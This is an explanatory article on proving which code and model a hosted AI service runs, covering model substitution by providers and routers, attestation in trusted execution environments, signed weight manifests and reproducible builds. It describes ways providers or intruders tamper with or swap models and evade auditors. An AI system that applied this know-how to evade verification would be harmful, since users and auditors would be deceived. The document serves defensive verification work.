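# Proving which code and which model an AI service runs

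## What would it take to prove which code and model an AI service runs?

Most people who use a large language model reach it over the internet, through a company (the provider) that runs the model in a data center. An endpoint is the address at which a provider offers one named model. A user's program sends the model's name and some text to the endpoint and receives text back. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on identifying models by their outputs, observes that the name is only a string and that nothing in the exchange proves the advertised model wrote the answer. The reply also does not identify the serving stack, which is all the software between request and reply: the operating system, drivers, the program that runs the model, and its settings.

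*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for checking commercial model services, lists ways a provider can save money while keeping the same model name. It can use a smaller model during busy periods, skip layers of calculation, shorten the model's memory of the conversation, substitute cheaper hidden instructions, or reuse a stored answer to a similar earlier question. According to Song, the visible text alone will not reveal any of these changes if the provider makes them on only a small share of requests. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models from secure hardware, notes that an accidental misconfiguration can also silently lower quality.

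### A provider and its promise

A language model consists of a fixed sequence of calculations and its weights, the numbers that training produced. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, in a process called sampling. If "blue" has a probability of 80% after "The sky is", the software will choose it about eight times in ten. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question, so a different answer doesn't by itself show that the provider changed the model.

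Quantization means storing or computing the model's numbers with fewer bits. A weight of 0.137 might become 0.125. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 35 gigabytes at 4 bits.

Suppose a provider offers an open-weight model of this size, meaning one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The provider promises on its website to run the published weights at 16-bit precision on open-source software. This is close to the easiest case for a skeptical customer, who knows what should be running and can obtain both the weights and the code. With a closed model, the customer has no copy to compare against, and an outsider can at most hope to check that the provider keeps using the same weights.

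### Who could deceive whom

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of hosted models, observes that most model-centered security research assumes the provider can be trusted. Yet the provider has a clear motive to cheat. In the example, it charges for 16-bit service but could save memory by running a 4-bit copy, which needs only a quarter as much.

A company may also have non-financial reasons to interfere with a model's answers. In a June 2026 technical report on its model Claude Fable, Anthropic disclosed that it would silently degrade answers, for instance by modifying the prompt, if an automated classifier detected someone using Fable to develop frontier language models in violation of the terms of service. After a public outcry, Anthropic reversed the policy, and it now visibly routes such requests to another model. Forethought's *Notes on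 Inference Integrity* argues that a company could do the same to one demographic group or one person without disclosing it, and that governments could press companies to do so. A company could do this by editing the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

Users often reach a provider through an intermediary, or router. Aggregators such as OpenRouter accept requests at one address and pass them on to many providers, while resellers sell access they bought elsewhere. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router ends the client's encrypted connection and opens a separate one to the provider, so the client cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute. A dishonest router can therefore substitute a cheaper model and keep the difference in price. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites earlier research which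 found that malicious routers can also steal secrets or tamper with the commands a model sends to a user's software tools.

There is good evidence of problems with unofficial resellers of AI models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they get them. They traced 17 such services through the code of 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven of the 24 failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's answers with those typical of known models. On a benchmark of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching a different model suggests substitution but does not prove it, or establish the operator's intent. They also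 tested only three services, chosen partly for popularity, so their results are weak evidence about resellers in general.

Many providers rent their machines from a cloud operator, which controls a layer of software beneath the provider's own and could use it to read prompts, copy a secret model or alter files. Tinfoil, for example, designs its service assuming that this lower layer may tamper with the disk even after the provider has checked its contents.

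Intruders can get into the same position. Over several months, researchers at the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing a unique web address and fake keys to an Amazon cloud account. When someone tried a key, the researchers could work out which prompt that person had read. Dragos said intruders had breached at least three providers (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026), and OpenRouter removed three providers from its service in November 2026. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the thefts had lasted for months. These intruders took data. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also raises the case of an attacker who alters the model's answer before it reaches the user.

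Users are mostly the ones who could be cheated, although a customer could also invent a bad reply and blame the provider to get a refund. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that outside auditors and evaluators cannot confirm that the model they tested is the model the public gets. A provider could earn a clean report by showing the auditor one model and selling another.

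### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The provider's promise in the example bundles together four separate claims:

- The build claim: this source code produced this binary (the program in the form that a machine executes).
- The loading claim: this machine has loaded that binary.
- The weights claim: the machine has loaded these weights and settings with it.
- The reply claim: this particular reply came from them.

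Any of these claims can be true while another is false. The published code may compile into the published program, but the machine may run a modified one. The machine may run the right program but load a 4-bit version of the weights instead of the original. The program and weights may both be right, but a router may have sent this customer's question to a smaller model elsewhere.

Evidence for all four rests on a few tools. One is the hash, a short code computed from a file in such a way that nobody can in practice find two different files with the same code. A 32-byte hash is enough to identify the 140 gigabytes of weights in the example, and changing any single bit gives a different hash. But the provider can publish the correct hash on its website and serve something else, because a hash only identifies a file.

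A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If the provider signs "the dose is 10 mg" and someone changes the 10 to 100, the check fails. The signature shows who vouched for the text but not whether it is true. As Song notes, a provider's signed receipt naming the model is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

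For the loading claim, the customer wants evidence from something the provider does not control. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the machine's owner and operator. A program inside it can decrypt a customer's prompt while the machine's administrators see only encrypted data. As software loads, the hardware records a hash of it, called a measurement. The hardware can then sign a report of the measurements, called an attestation. In the example, the customer's program would compare the reported measurement with the reference value, which is the measurement expected from the published release, and send no prompt if they differed. Checking the signature relies on the chip maker's keys, so the customer must also trust the chip maker.

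Attesting the program does not by itself prove which weights the service uses. Tinfoil explains that the hardware measures the machine as it starts, before the machine reads the weights from disk. Tinfoil therefore includes the expected hash of the weights, and the code that enforces it, in that startup measurement.

The reply claim needs a definition before anyone can test it, because sampling makes replies vary. Zhou and colleagues offer one under the name of service integrity. Let $M^*$ be the model that the customer contracted for, $S$ whatever actually answers, and $x$ a request. Then $M^*(x)$ and $S(x)$ are probability distributions over complete replies, and service integrity requires, for every request in the workload,

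$$D(S(x),\, M^*(x)) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad c(S,x) = \pi(\tau_S(x)).$$

Here $D$ is an agreed measure of the distance between two distributions, and $\epsilon$ allows for harmless numerical differences between machines. The equation on the right concerns the bill, where $\tau_S(x)$ is the number of tokens the service actually used, $\pi$ is the published price formula and $c$ is the amount charged. A single reply cannot show whether the inequality holds, because the wrong model will often give a good answer.

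The definition also covers only behavior. A service running an 8-bit copy of the example model would meet it if the replies were within $\epsilon$ of the original's and the provider billed correctly, even though the provider had promised 16-bit precision. A customer who wants that promise kept needs evidence about the file and the arithmetic. Evidence from outputs may be enough for a customer who cares only about the answers.

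### From source code to reply

In the example, the four claims become a chain of seven links. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) traces much the same path through services that use TEEs, from public source code to a proxy that decrypts the prompt and passes it to the program running the model. The later links also draw on Grace Kind, who distinguishes four kinds of integrity: that of the user's input, the parameters sent with it (such as a length limit), the model, and the output.

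| Link | How it could break in the example | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code to binary | Someone slips in a change during the build | A reproducible build (anyone who repeats it gets the same binary, bit for bit); a public log of releases |
| Binary to running machine | The operator starts a modified program | Attestation, compared with the reference value |
| Published weights to loaded weights | The provider loads a 4-bit copy or an older version | A hash of the weights inside the attested measurement; statistical tests of outputs |
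| Declared settings to actual settings | Someone adds a hidden instruction or shortens the context | Measurement of the configuration files; a published commitment to the settings |
| User's request to model | A router edits the request or sends it elsewhere | Encryption to a key that exists only inside the attested machine |
| Model to tokens | The software skips layers or returns a stored answer | Recomputation by someone who holds the weights; a cryptographic proof |
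| Tokens to user | An intermediary rewrites the reply | A signature or encryption with a key tied to the attested machine |

None of this evidence shows that the published source code is free of flaws or back doors. Someone competent has to read the code to check for them.

The kinds of evidence also have different requirements. A customer relying on a TEE must trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and assume that nothing leaks through side channels such as timing. Song points out that recomputation works when the checker has the weights, the full input and the random seed used in sampling, but a customer of a closed model has only part of the input. Cryptographic proofs remove most of the need for that trust but require much more computation. Pogorelec reports an overhead of about 72 times per GPU for FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic collaborators.

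Evidence for the reply claim does not always prove the earlier claims either. Song's proposed proof would show that the provider holds a record of a computation that fits the committed model and produced this reply, but not which processor did the work. A customer could therefore be confident about the model without knowing what other software had read the prompt, which matters a lot if the prompt contains medical records.

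### Preventing a swap, detecting it, proving it to others

Some of these measures stop a swap before it can affect anyone. With Tinfoil's disk check, a block of weights that does not match the hash causes a read error and never reaches the program. Such protection works only while it is switched on. Phala, which sells only TEE-based service, was breached in 2026, and Miller reports that the server involved was running in a developer bypass mode.

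Other measures can reveal a swap after it happens. A customer can statistically compare an endpoint's answers with those of a trusted copy, or an auditor can recompute a past reply. *TOPLOC*, a method published in 2025, has the provider keep a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations so that an auditor can check them. In its developers' tests, it caught every changed model, prompt and number format without a false alarm. These measures don't protect people who act on the wrong model's answers before the swap is detected. Zhang and colleagues also note that an endpoint that passes their checks in one period may not stay the same in the next.

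Convincing someone else is even harder. A customer who has run a statistical test has a file of replies, but the provider can claim the customer made them up. AntSeed, a network in which buyers purchase model replies from independent sellers, has the seller sign a record containing hashes of the request and the response, so the seller can't later deny having served those bytes. The signature doesn't show which model produced them, but a third party who has the weights and the other inputs to the calculation could check by recomputing the signed reply. Anyone who receives a cryptographic proof can check it without such an arrangement. Attestations can also serve as evidence later if someone has kept them in a public log.

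Customers cannot set up most of this themselves. Zhou and colleagues assessed 50 defenses against all kinds of threats to hosted models, and 30 of them require the provider to act, including all the cryptographic and hardware mechanisms. For service integrity, they found only one defense that a customer can run alone, a statistical comparison of an endpoint's outputs with those of the published weights. The customer in the example could use this comparison now, but it would not show whether the bill was correct. A customer of a closed model has no published weights to compare against, and could use it only to see whether the service had changed since the last test.

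## How does a client check what a server has loaded?

When a provider runs its service in a TEE, the customer's software can check the provider's claim about what it has loaded before sending a prompt. jer and extro (2026) describe a client that does this in *confidential processing*. Their company, sol pbc, makes a journaling app that runs a small model on the user's computer, or on a machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud if the computer is too weak. Before using the cloud machine, the app requests signed evidence about the machine's processor, the software it started and its GPU, the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic. If any check fails, the app sends nothing.

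### One verification in order

The client starts by sending a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The server must include the nonce in the evidence that its hardware signs. Otherwise the provider could run the approved software once, keep the signed evidence, and replay it for months while running something else.

The processor then reports its measurements. Many cloud services run whole virtual machines inside a TEE, called confidential virtual machines, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. On an AMD chip, a separate security processor signs the report. According to AMD's specification, the report has a 64-byte field, REPORT_DATA, which software inside the virtual machine can fill with any data. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains that the company's product Contrast fills it with a hash of the client's nonce and the machine's public encryption key. On an Intel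 chip, the processor first protects the report with a code that only the same processor can check. According to Intel's TDX specification, a small program in its own TEE typically verifies that code and then signs the report so that outsiders can check it.

The GPU supplies its own report, because it is a separate chip and the weights and the prompt pass through it. NVIDIA added confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues explain in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). According to a developer's post on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the client generates a nonce, and the GPU's driver then obtains signed measurements of the driver and firmware from a processor on the GPU. Without this report, approved software on the main processor could pass the prompt to a GPU whose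 debugging features let the operator copy its memory.

A GPU report alone isn't enough, because it does not describe the software that sends work to the GPU. Intel, which runs a verification service, says that checking both the processor and the GPU is more secure than checking only the GPU. Secret Network, which offers confidential virtual machines, links its processor and GPU reports by putting the GPU report's nonce in the processor report's REPORT_DATA field.

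Next, the client checks the signatures. The key that signed an AMD report has a certificate from an AMD authority, which has one from AMD's root authority. Contrast's client carries copies of both authorities' certificates. The GPU has its own chain, which leads to NVIDIA. These checks stop a provider from forging a report with any measurements it wants. The client should also check whether the chip maker has revoked any of the certificates, for instance after a key leaked. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* documents a second nonce for this query, so nobody can replay an answer from before the revocation. jer and extro acknowledge that their app does not yet check AMD's revocation list.

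A genuine chip may still run outdated firmware with a known security hole. AMD chips derive their signing key from a secret unique to the chip and from the version numbers of its firmware, so a signature made for one version will not pass as another. According to AMD, the operator's software sets the version that the chip reports, but cannot set it newer than the installed version. The client can therefore reject a chip that reports a version below a minimum. jer and extro set their minimum at the version their machines reported when they approved the software, and say this may not be AMD's newest.

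The client then compares the measurements with the reference values for the approved release to detect a modified program. jer and extro compile these values into the app, so they cannot change what it accepts without shipping everyone a new version. NVIDIA publishes reference values for its drivers and firmware through an online service, which an IETF wiki page documents. The client must also check the flags in the report, because a virtual machine started in debug mode can have the right measurements while the operator reads its memory.

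All of these checks can pass while the client is connected to the wrong machine. Suppose the provider owns one machine that runs the approved software and a second that logs every prompt. The client connects to the second machine, which forwards the client's nonce to the first and relays the valid report it gets back.

To stop this, the software on the honest machine creates an encryption key pair inside the TEE and puts the public key, or a hash of it, in the signed report. The customer encrypts the prompt so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. The cheap machine can still forward or drop the encrypted prompt but cannot decrypt it. The operator also can't get an AMD report on the honest machine that contains a key the operator chose, because the firmware fills REPORT_DATA with zeros if the host system requests the report.

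jer and extro compared their service with those of Apple, Meta, Tinfoil and Privatemode, and found that all five tie the session to a key in the evidence. In their own service, the machine also signs a value that both ends derive from the live TLS session (TLS is the encryption behind "https" addresses). That ties the evidence to one particular connection. Their evidence still does not show who owns the machine or where it stands, so a stranger's machine running the same software could pass.

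The client sends the prompt only at this point. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a Stanford prototype in which every message also carries a signature and a nonce, so an intermediary can't replay old messages within the session. The researchers found that the protection added negligible delay with a model as large as Qwen-32B.

Customers can use existing tools instead of writing all this themselves. Google Cloud offers a client library and a server library that set up an attested session and then encrypt prompts and replies. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service that uses Intel's verification service to check the evidence. Using a verification service is simpler for the customer, but the customer then has to trust that service as well.

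### How one short value records a whole start-up

A machine loads many pieces of software as it starts, but the processor keeps only a few measurements. It therefore folds each new item into the previous value:

$$\text{new} = H(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{item})$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, and the bars join the old value and the item end to end. Intel and AMD both use SHA-384, which gives a 48-byte result.

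In a toy version of the chaining, $H$ multiplies the register's old value by 7, adds the item, and keeps the last two digits. The firmware is 12, the kernel (the core of the operating system) is 35, and the settings are 58. The register starts at 0.

| What the machine loads | Register after each item | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, kernel, settings | 12, 19, 91 | 91 |
| Firmware, settings, kernel | 12, 42, 29 | 29 |
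| Firmware, settings | 12, 42 | 42 |

A client that expects 91 will reject the second and third machines. Software on the machine can add items to the register but cannot directly set it to a chosen value. Under the toy rule, an attacker who left out the kernel and reached 42 could still easily get to 91 by loading one more item, numbered 97. Nobody knows how to find such an item for SHA-384.

The final value shows only that something differs. To help the client find out what, the machine can supply a log of the items. If the client repeats the calculation from the log and gets the signed value, the log is complete and in the right order.

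### What each register covers

TDX gives each virtual machine a register called MRTD, which records a measurement of the machine's initial contents and becomes fixed when the launch ends. It also provides four runtime registers, RTMR[0] to RTMR[3], which software in the machine can extend later. SEV-SNP has a single launch digest. The security processor extends it with each page of memory that the operator's software supplies during launch, along with data about that page.

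The chip makers leave much of the use of these registers to whoever builds the system. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* lists the following:

| Register | What Google Cloud measures into it |
|---|---|
| MRTD (TDX) | The virtual firmware that starts the machine |
| RTMR[0] (TDX) | The firmware's configuration, including its secure-boot settings |
| RTMR[1] (TDX) | The boot loader |
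| RTMR[2] (TDX) | The kernel and the options passed to it |
| RTMR[3] (TDX) | Whatever the user's own software adds |
| Launch digest (SEV-SNP) | The virtual firmware, the starting state of each virtual processor, and the structure of some special memory pages |

The SEV-SNP digest includes the starting state of every virtual processor, so the same software gives a different digest on a machine with more virtual processors. A client therefore needs a reference value for each machine size the provider uses.

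The SEV-SNP digest on Google Cloud also leaves out the kernel. Measurements of the kernel's options and other later stages go into a virtual TPM, which imitates a security chip in software, and Google Cloud notes that software rather than hardware attests to them. Edgeless Systems sets up Contrast so that the launch digest covers the kernel, its options and the initial file system. Secret Network's digest also includes the main file system and a file that lists the programs to run. A valid SEV-SNP report can therefore cover the whole machine or little more than its firmware, so the customer has to find out what the digest includes.

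### Getting the weights into the measurement

Google Cloud's list does not include a model. The machine reads the weights only after it starts up, so the provider has to connect them to the measurement in some other way.

The simplest method is a manifest, a list of the model's files with a hash of each. The provider puts a hash of the manifest into the measured software, together with code that hashes every file and stops if any hash doesn't match the manifest. On TDX, the loading program could instead add the manifest's hash to RTMR[3], which would let the provider change models without changing the measurement of the software. In both cases the customer relies on the measured program to check or record what it loads, so a reviewer needs to read that part of the source code closely.

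Hashing all 140 gigabytes of the example model takes about 70 seconds at two gigabytes per second, and an operator who controls the disk could change a file after the check but before the machine uses it. A provider can avoid both problems by checking each block whenever the machine reads it, as Tinfoil does. Such checks normally rely on a tree of hashes. With blocks of 4,096 bytes, the example model has about 34 million blocks. The provider hashes each one, packs the 32-byte hashes into new blocks, 128 to a block, hashes those, and repeats until a single root hash remains. Only the root needs to go into the measurement. To check any one block against the root, the machine computes five hashes instead of 34 million.

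A provider can also encrypt the weights and have a key server release the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes shipping weights in an encrypted container image (a standard software package) that is unusable until it reaches an attested machine. This protects the owner's weights from theft, but it gives the customer weaker evidence of which model is loaded, because an owner who holds an ordinary encryption key can use it to encrypt a different model.

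### Signed manifests

A customer who receives a manifest from the provider still needs to know that it describes the developer's real files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard for this called OpenSSF Model Signing. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full release of the standard's software in April 2025.

The developer's software hashes every file in the model. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, it lists each file's path and hash in a manifest. The developer then signs the whole manifest once and stores the signature in a separate file. According to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, the software verifies a model by checking the signature, then hashing the files again and comparing the results with the manifest.

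The list can include the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Signing the whole list prevents someone from combining the weights of one version with the configuration of another, which separate signatures on each file would allow. NVIDIA signs every version of the models in its NGC catalog this way.

A provider could still download a correctly signed model, verify it, and then serve a 4-bit copy. The customer can rule that out if the attested measurement includes the manifest's hash. They can then check the developer's signature on the manifest and match the manifest's hash to the one in the processor's report.

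Even then, some serving software can reduce the precision of the weights while loading them, and the files on disk would still match the manifest. A customer who was promised 16-bit service therefore needs the measurement to cover the software's settings too.

### What a hash shows about a closed model

A customer of a closed model has no published files to compare with the provider's hash. If the provider's attestations contain the same weights hash in January and June, the customer knows that the service loaded the same files both times. But those files could be the company's best model or a much smaller one, because only the provider has linked the hash to a product name. If the hash changes in July, the customer cannot tell whether the provider made a small correction or replaced the whole model.

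A hash could expose a provider that sold an unmodified open model as its own, because anyone can hash the published files. The provider could avoid detection by changing a single weight. The provider has to hash the decrypted files, because encrypting the same weights twice normally gives two different results, and a hash of the encrypted files could therefore change while the model stayed the same. To link the hash to a particular model, someone with access to the files has to vouch for them.

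### Anthropic's design for closed models

In June 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, published *Confidential Inference Systems*, a design for serving closed models from TEEs. It is meant for a setting where the model's owner, the user and the cloud operator do not trust one another. The owner wants to keep the weights secret, the user wants to keep the prompts and replies secret, and the operator wants to assure both that it can't read either.

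At the center is a program inside a TEE that loads a model and runs it. The program contains no secrets, so the parties can all inspect its source code. The weights sit encrypted in ordinary storage, and the program obtains the key to them in four steps:

1. A key server holds the decryption key.
2. The program opens an encrypted connection to the key server through software that the operator runs outside the TEE.
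3. The program sends an attestation containing a new public key.
4. The key server checks the attestation, encrypts the decryption key with the new public key, and returns it.

A dishonest operator can relay these messages but can't use the reply, for the same reason that the cheap machine could not read the prompt. The paper gives two options for the user's data. The operator can decrypt the prompt, and so see it, before passing it to the TEE, or the client can check the attestation itself and encrypt the prompt with the attested key.

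Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe two ways to include a GPU. One uses a GPU with its own TEE, such as NVIDIA's H100. The other attaches an ordinary GPU to the processor's TEE. They say this second method is not airtight because the data travels to the GPU unencrypted.

Choosing where to put the key server is harder. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient option, but an intruder who took over the model owner's administrator account could edit the access rules and decrypt the weights. An owner that runs a key server on its own machine avoids that risk but must build the server securely and protect its connection over an outside network. A key server inside the TEE keeps the key there from the moment it is created. The research organization RAND effectively requires this for models whose theft would be most dangerous, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that this is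 difficult with some current TEEs because they lack permanent storage.

The key server also has to stop accepting old versions of the loading program. If a past version had a security flaw, an attacker could start it on a real TEE. Its attestation would be genuine, and the server would release the key unless the owner had removed that version from the approved list. The same problem applies to the reference values in a user's client. jer and extro replaced a flawed image in November 2026, but the old one stayed in service while users updated, and their app accepts both images.

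*OpenPcc* (2026), a later system for confidential model serving, calls the paper a high-level design, and the paper does not describe a service in operation. The design's main purpose is secrecy. Its loading program is deliberately generic, so it can run many different models with the same measurement. A user who verified the program would know that the operator could not read the prompt, but not which of Anthropic's models was answering. Even to show that the model had stayed the same, the program would have to hash the decrypted weights and include the hash in its attestation, and the design has no such step.

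## How can an outsider confirm that a binary was built from the published source?

An attestation contains hashes of binaries, but reviewers read source code. In the running example, the provider could publish clean code, compile a version that also copies every prompt to a log, and publish that version's measurement as the reference value. The customer's checks would all pass. Poll and Meyer, in *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, point out that reference values often come from a third party and that customers cannot audit their origin.

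A list of the software's components can't confirm that a binary was built from the published source, because a builder can publish a harmless-looking list and still put malware in the package (Lebon 2026, *Reproducible builds in Project Hummingbird*).

An outsider can instead repeat the build. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce bit-for-bit identical files. The outsider downloads the source, builds it in the specified environment, and compares the hash of the result with the published one. If the provider had secretly added the logging code, the hashes would differ.

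Most customers won't rebuild the binary themselves, and a customer who relies on one rebuilder has to trust that rebuilder. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* describes several parties rebuilding the same software and treating any result that differs as suspect. If five unrelated organizations publish the same hash, an attacker would have to compromise all five to mislead a customer who checks them all.

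### Why two honest builds differ

Build tools put a lot into their output that is not in the source code, and a single different byte changes the hash.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build writes today's date into a file | Set a fixed date, such as the date of the source version |
| File order | An archive lists files in whatever order the disk returns them | Sort the files by name |
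| Build paths | The program records that someone compiled it in /home/anna | Build in a fixed directory, or remove the path |
| Unpinned dependencies | "Install flask" fetches a newer version next month | Specify exact versions and hashes |
| Parallelism | Two compilation jobs finish in a different order | Sort their results, or run one job at a time |
| Compiler version | A newer compiler generates different instructions | Specify the exact compiler |
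| Logs and caches | The package installer records when it ran | Delete these files before saving the image |

In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) rebuilt an official container image for the Go programming language from its recipe. A container image packages a program with the libraries and files it needs, in layers. The 60-megabyte layer containing Go matched the published one exactly. Two small layers differed, one by only nine bytes in size, so the whole image had a different hash.

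Dependencies can also change without anyone editing the recipe. The developers of Dangerzone, a tool for opening suspicious documents safely, found that their build was downloading packages from Debian's main archive, whose contents change. Dangerzone's *Reproducing the reproducible images* (2026) recommends a script that makes the build use a dated snapshot of the archive.

Before ignoring a difference that looks harmless, such as a date, someone has to establish that it is the only difference, and GNU's *Reproducible Builds* warns that this can be difficult.

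### Nix and Guix

Nix is a package manager designed to control everything that goes into a build. Each package has a recipe that lists its source code, build scripts and dependencies. Nix hashes these inputs and includes the hash in the output directory's name, so changing any input produces a new directory. It runs the build in a sandbox that blocks access to undeclared dependencies, even if they are installed on the machine. Guix, from the GNU project, works on the same principle.

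The directory's name depends only on the inputs, so two builds with the same name can contain different bits. For instance, a compiler may insert a random identifier or record the number of processor cores.

Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, measured how often rebuilding a package from source produces the same binary that was distributed. They took 17 snapshots of Nix's package collection from 2017 to 2023, ran 709,816 builds, and compared the results with the binaries Nix had distributed at the time. Apart from a drop in 2020, between 69% and 91% of packages matched bit for bit, and the share rose over time. An update to pip, Python's package installer, caused the drop by changing how pip compiled Python files. Only 6% of Python packages matched in June 2020, compared with 98% in April 2023.

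These results are encouraging, but the researchers took each package's dependencies prebuilt from Nix's official store, so a match covers only one step of the build. It does not show that anyone could rebuild the whole system from the compiler up. Malka and colleagues also cite a reproducibility rate above 95% for Debian, a smaller package collection with strict quality rules.

### Containers and Python packages

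Providers often ship AI software as containers, which rebuild identically far less often. Solarin randomly sampled 2,000 GitHub repositories with recipes for Docker, the most widely used container tool, and got 1,123 to build. Building each of these twice gave identical images for only 30 (2.7%). Fixing the timestamps made another 209 match, but 884 still differed. Both builds ran on the same platform, so this was an easier test than an outsider would face.

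In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) repeated 5,298 Docker builds that had succeeded in 2023. Less than two years later, 72% still built, and none produced an image with the original hash. Of the 1,116 new images that the researchers could compare with surviving originals, only four had identical files throughout. Whether a build followed the usual advice, such as pinning versions, explained little of the variation between images. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) found that the main obstacle with old Android apps was getting them to build at all. A provider that wants outsiders to check an old release therefore needs to archive its dependencies and build tools as well as its source.

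Python packages matter because much AI software is written in Python. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) tried to rebuild 10,449 popular releases with two automated tools. The first tool produced a package for 68% of the releases and the second for 57%, but only 15% and 19% of those packages, respectively, were identical to the published ones. Most of the variation came from descriptive files, such as one that records the packaging tool and its version. Dietrich and White wrote a program that ignores such differences. Among rebuilds that started from matching source code, it accepted 60% of the first tool's packages and 79% of the second's as equivalent.

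If a rebuilt package differs from the published one only in harmless ways, that is useful evidence that nobody tampered with the published package. But even harmless differences change the hash, so a disk image made with the rebuilt package will have a different hash too. The provider can avoid this by using the originally published package, identified by its hash, and letting others check separately that it is equivalent to its source.

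### A back door in the compiler

Even a perfect match doesn't fully prove that the binary is faithful to the source, because the rebuilders may all be using the same compromised compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described this attack in his 1984 Turing Award lecture.

Suppose an attacker changes a compiler's source code so that the compiler adds a back door whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who reads the source could spot this change, so the attacker adds a second one that makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles its own source. The attacker compiles this version once and then restores the clean source. From then on, compiling the clean source with the compromised compiler produces another compromised compiler, which still adds the back door to the login program. Ten independent rebuilders who downloaded this compiler would all get the same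 back door and the same hash.

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005, called diverse double-compiling. It needs a second compiler of unrelated origin. Let $s$ be the source code of the suspect compiler, $A$ its binary, and $T$ the second compiler. $T(s)$ means the binary that $T$ produces from $s$. The checker computes

$$B_1 = T(s), \qquad B_2 = B_1(s),$$

and then checks whether $B_2 = A(s)$.

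$B_1$ and $A$ normally contain different instructions, because different compilers produced them. But if both are faithful translations of $s$, they do the same thing, so they must produce identical output when they compile $s$. If $A$ carries Thompson's attack, $A(s)$ will contain the back door and $B_2$ will not. $T$ doesn't have to be free of flaws, but the test will miss the attack if $T$ carries it too. The compiler must also give the same output every time, so the method depends on reproducible builds. Passing the test shows that the compiler matches its source, but someone still has to read that source.

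Another reply is to avoid relying on a large ready-made compiler. The builder starts from a seed small enough for a person to inspect, uses it to build a very simple compiler, uses that to build a better one, and continues up to a modern compiler. In 2023 Guix's developers reported doing this from a program of 357 bytes. Their process still used a much larger ready-made program to run the build steps, and it ran on an existing operating system, so users had to trust both of those as well as the seed.

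### What a rebuilder can do with an AI serving image

The provider in the example might serve its model with vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models. The container would be several gigabytes and include many packages that other people compiled.

Dietrich and White's figures exclude the hardest of these, the 1,731 releases with compiled parts, which neither of their tools can rebuild. PyTorch, the library that vLLM uses for much of its arithmetic, has large compiled parts. Solarin uses the container recipe for llama-cpp-python, another library for running models, to illustrate habits that make images differ. The recipe starts from an NVIDIA image and leaves package lists and download caches behind.

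NVIDIA has published source code for its Linux kernel driver, but it distributes GPU firmware and important mathematical libraries only as binaries. An outsider can check that an image contains the exact binaries NVIDIA released, but cannot rebuild them from source.

Serving software may also compile small GPU programs, called kernels, when it starts or while it runs. It may time several versions and keep the fastest, so two machines with identical images can run different GPU code. The image's measurement can cover the compiler and the kernels' source, but not the compiled code. If the software saves compiled kernels to an unprotected disk and reloads them later, the machine's operator could replace them in between. The provider can prevent this by keeping the saved kernels in the TEE's memory or including them in the measured image.

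| Part of the service | What an outsider can do today |
|---|---|
| Virtual firmware and operating-system kernel | Rebuild them from source, if the provider has made the build reproducible |
| Debian or Ubuntu packages | Pin the distributed files by hash; rebuild many of them separately |
| Python packages without compiled parts | Pin them by hash; rebuild many, though few match exactly |
| Compiled packages such as PyTorch | Usually pin the published file by hash, although the source is public |
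| NVIDIA's closed libraries and firmware | Pin them by hash |
| Model weights | Pin them by hash |
| GPU kernels compiled at run time | Pin the compiler and the kernels' source |

A provider can honestly call an image reproducible even if it contains parts that outsiders cannot rebuild. Confer, an AI service that runs in TEEs, describes its image as fully reproducible. The image contains Ubuntu, NVIDIA drivers and vLLM. Repeating such a build can confirm that the image contains exactly the listed packages, but not that each package was built from its own published source.

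### Computing the expected measurement

A rebuilder who has the right files must still work out what the hardware should report. dstack, an open-source system for running containers in confidential virtual machines, has a documented procedure for this. According to Miller, NEAR AI and Phala both build their services on dstack.

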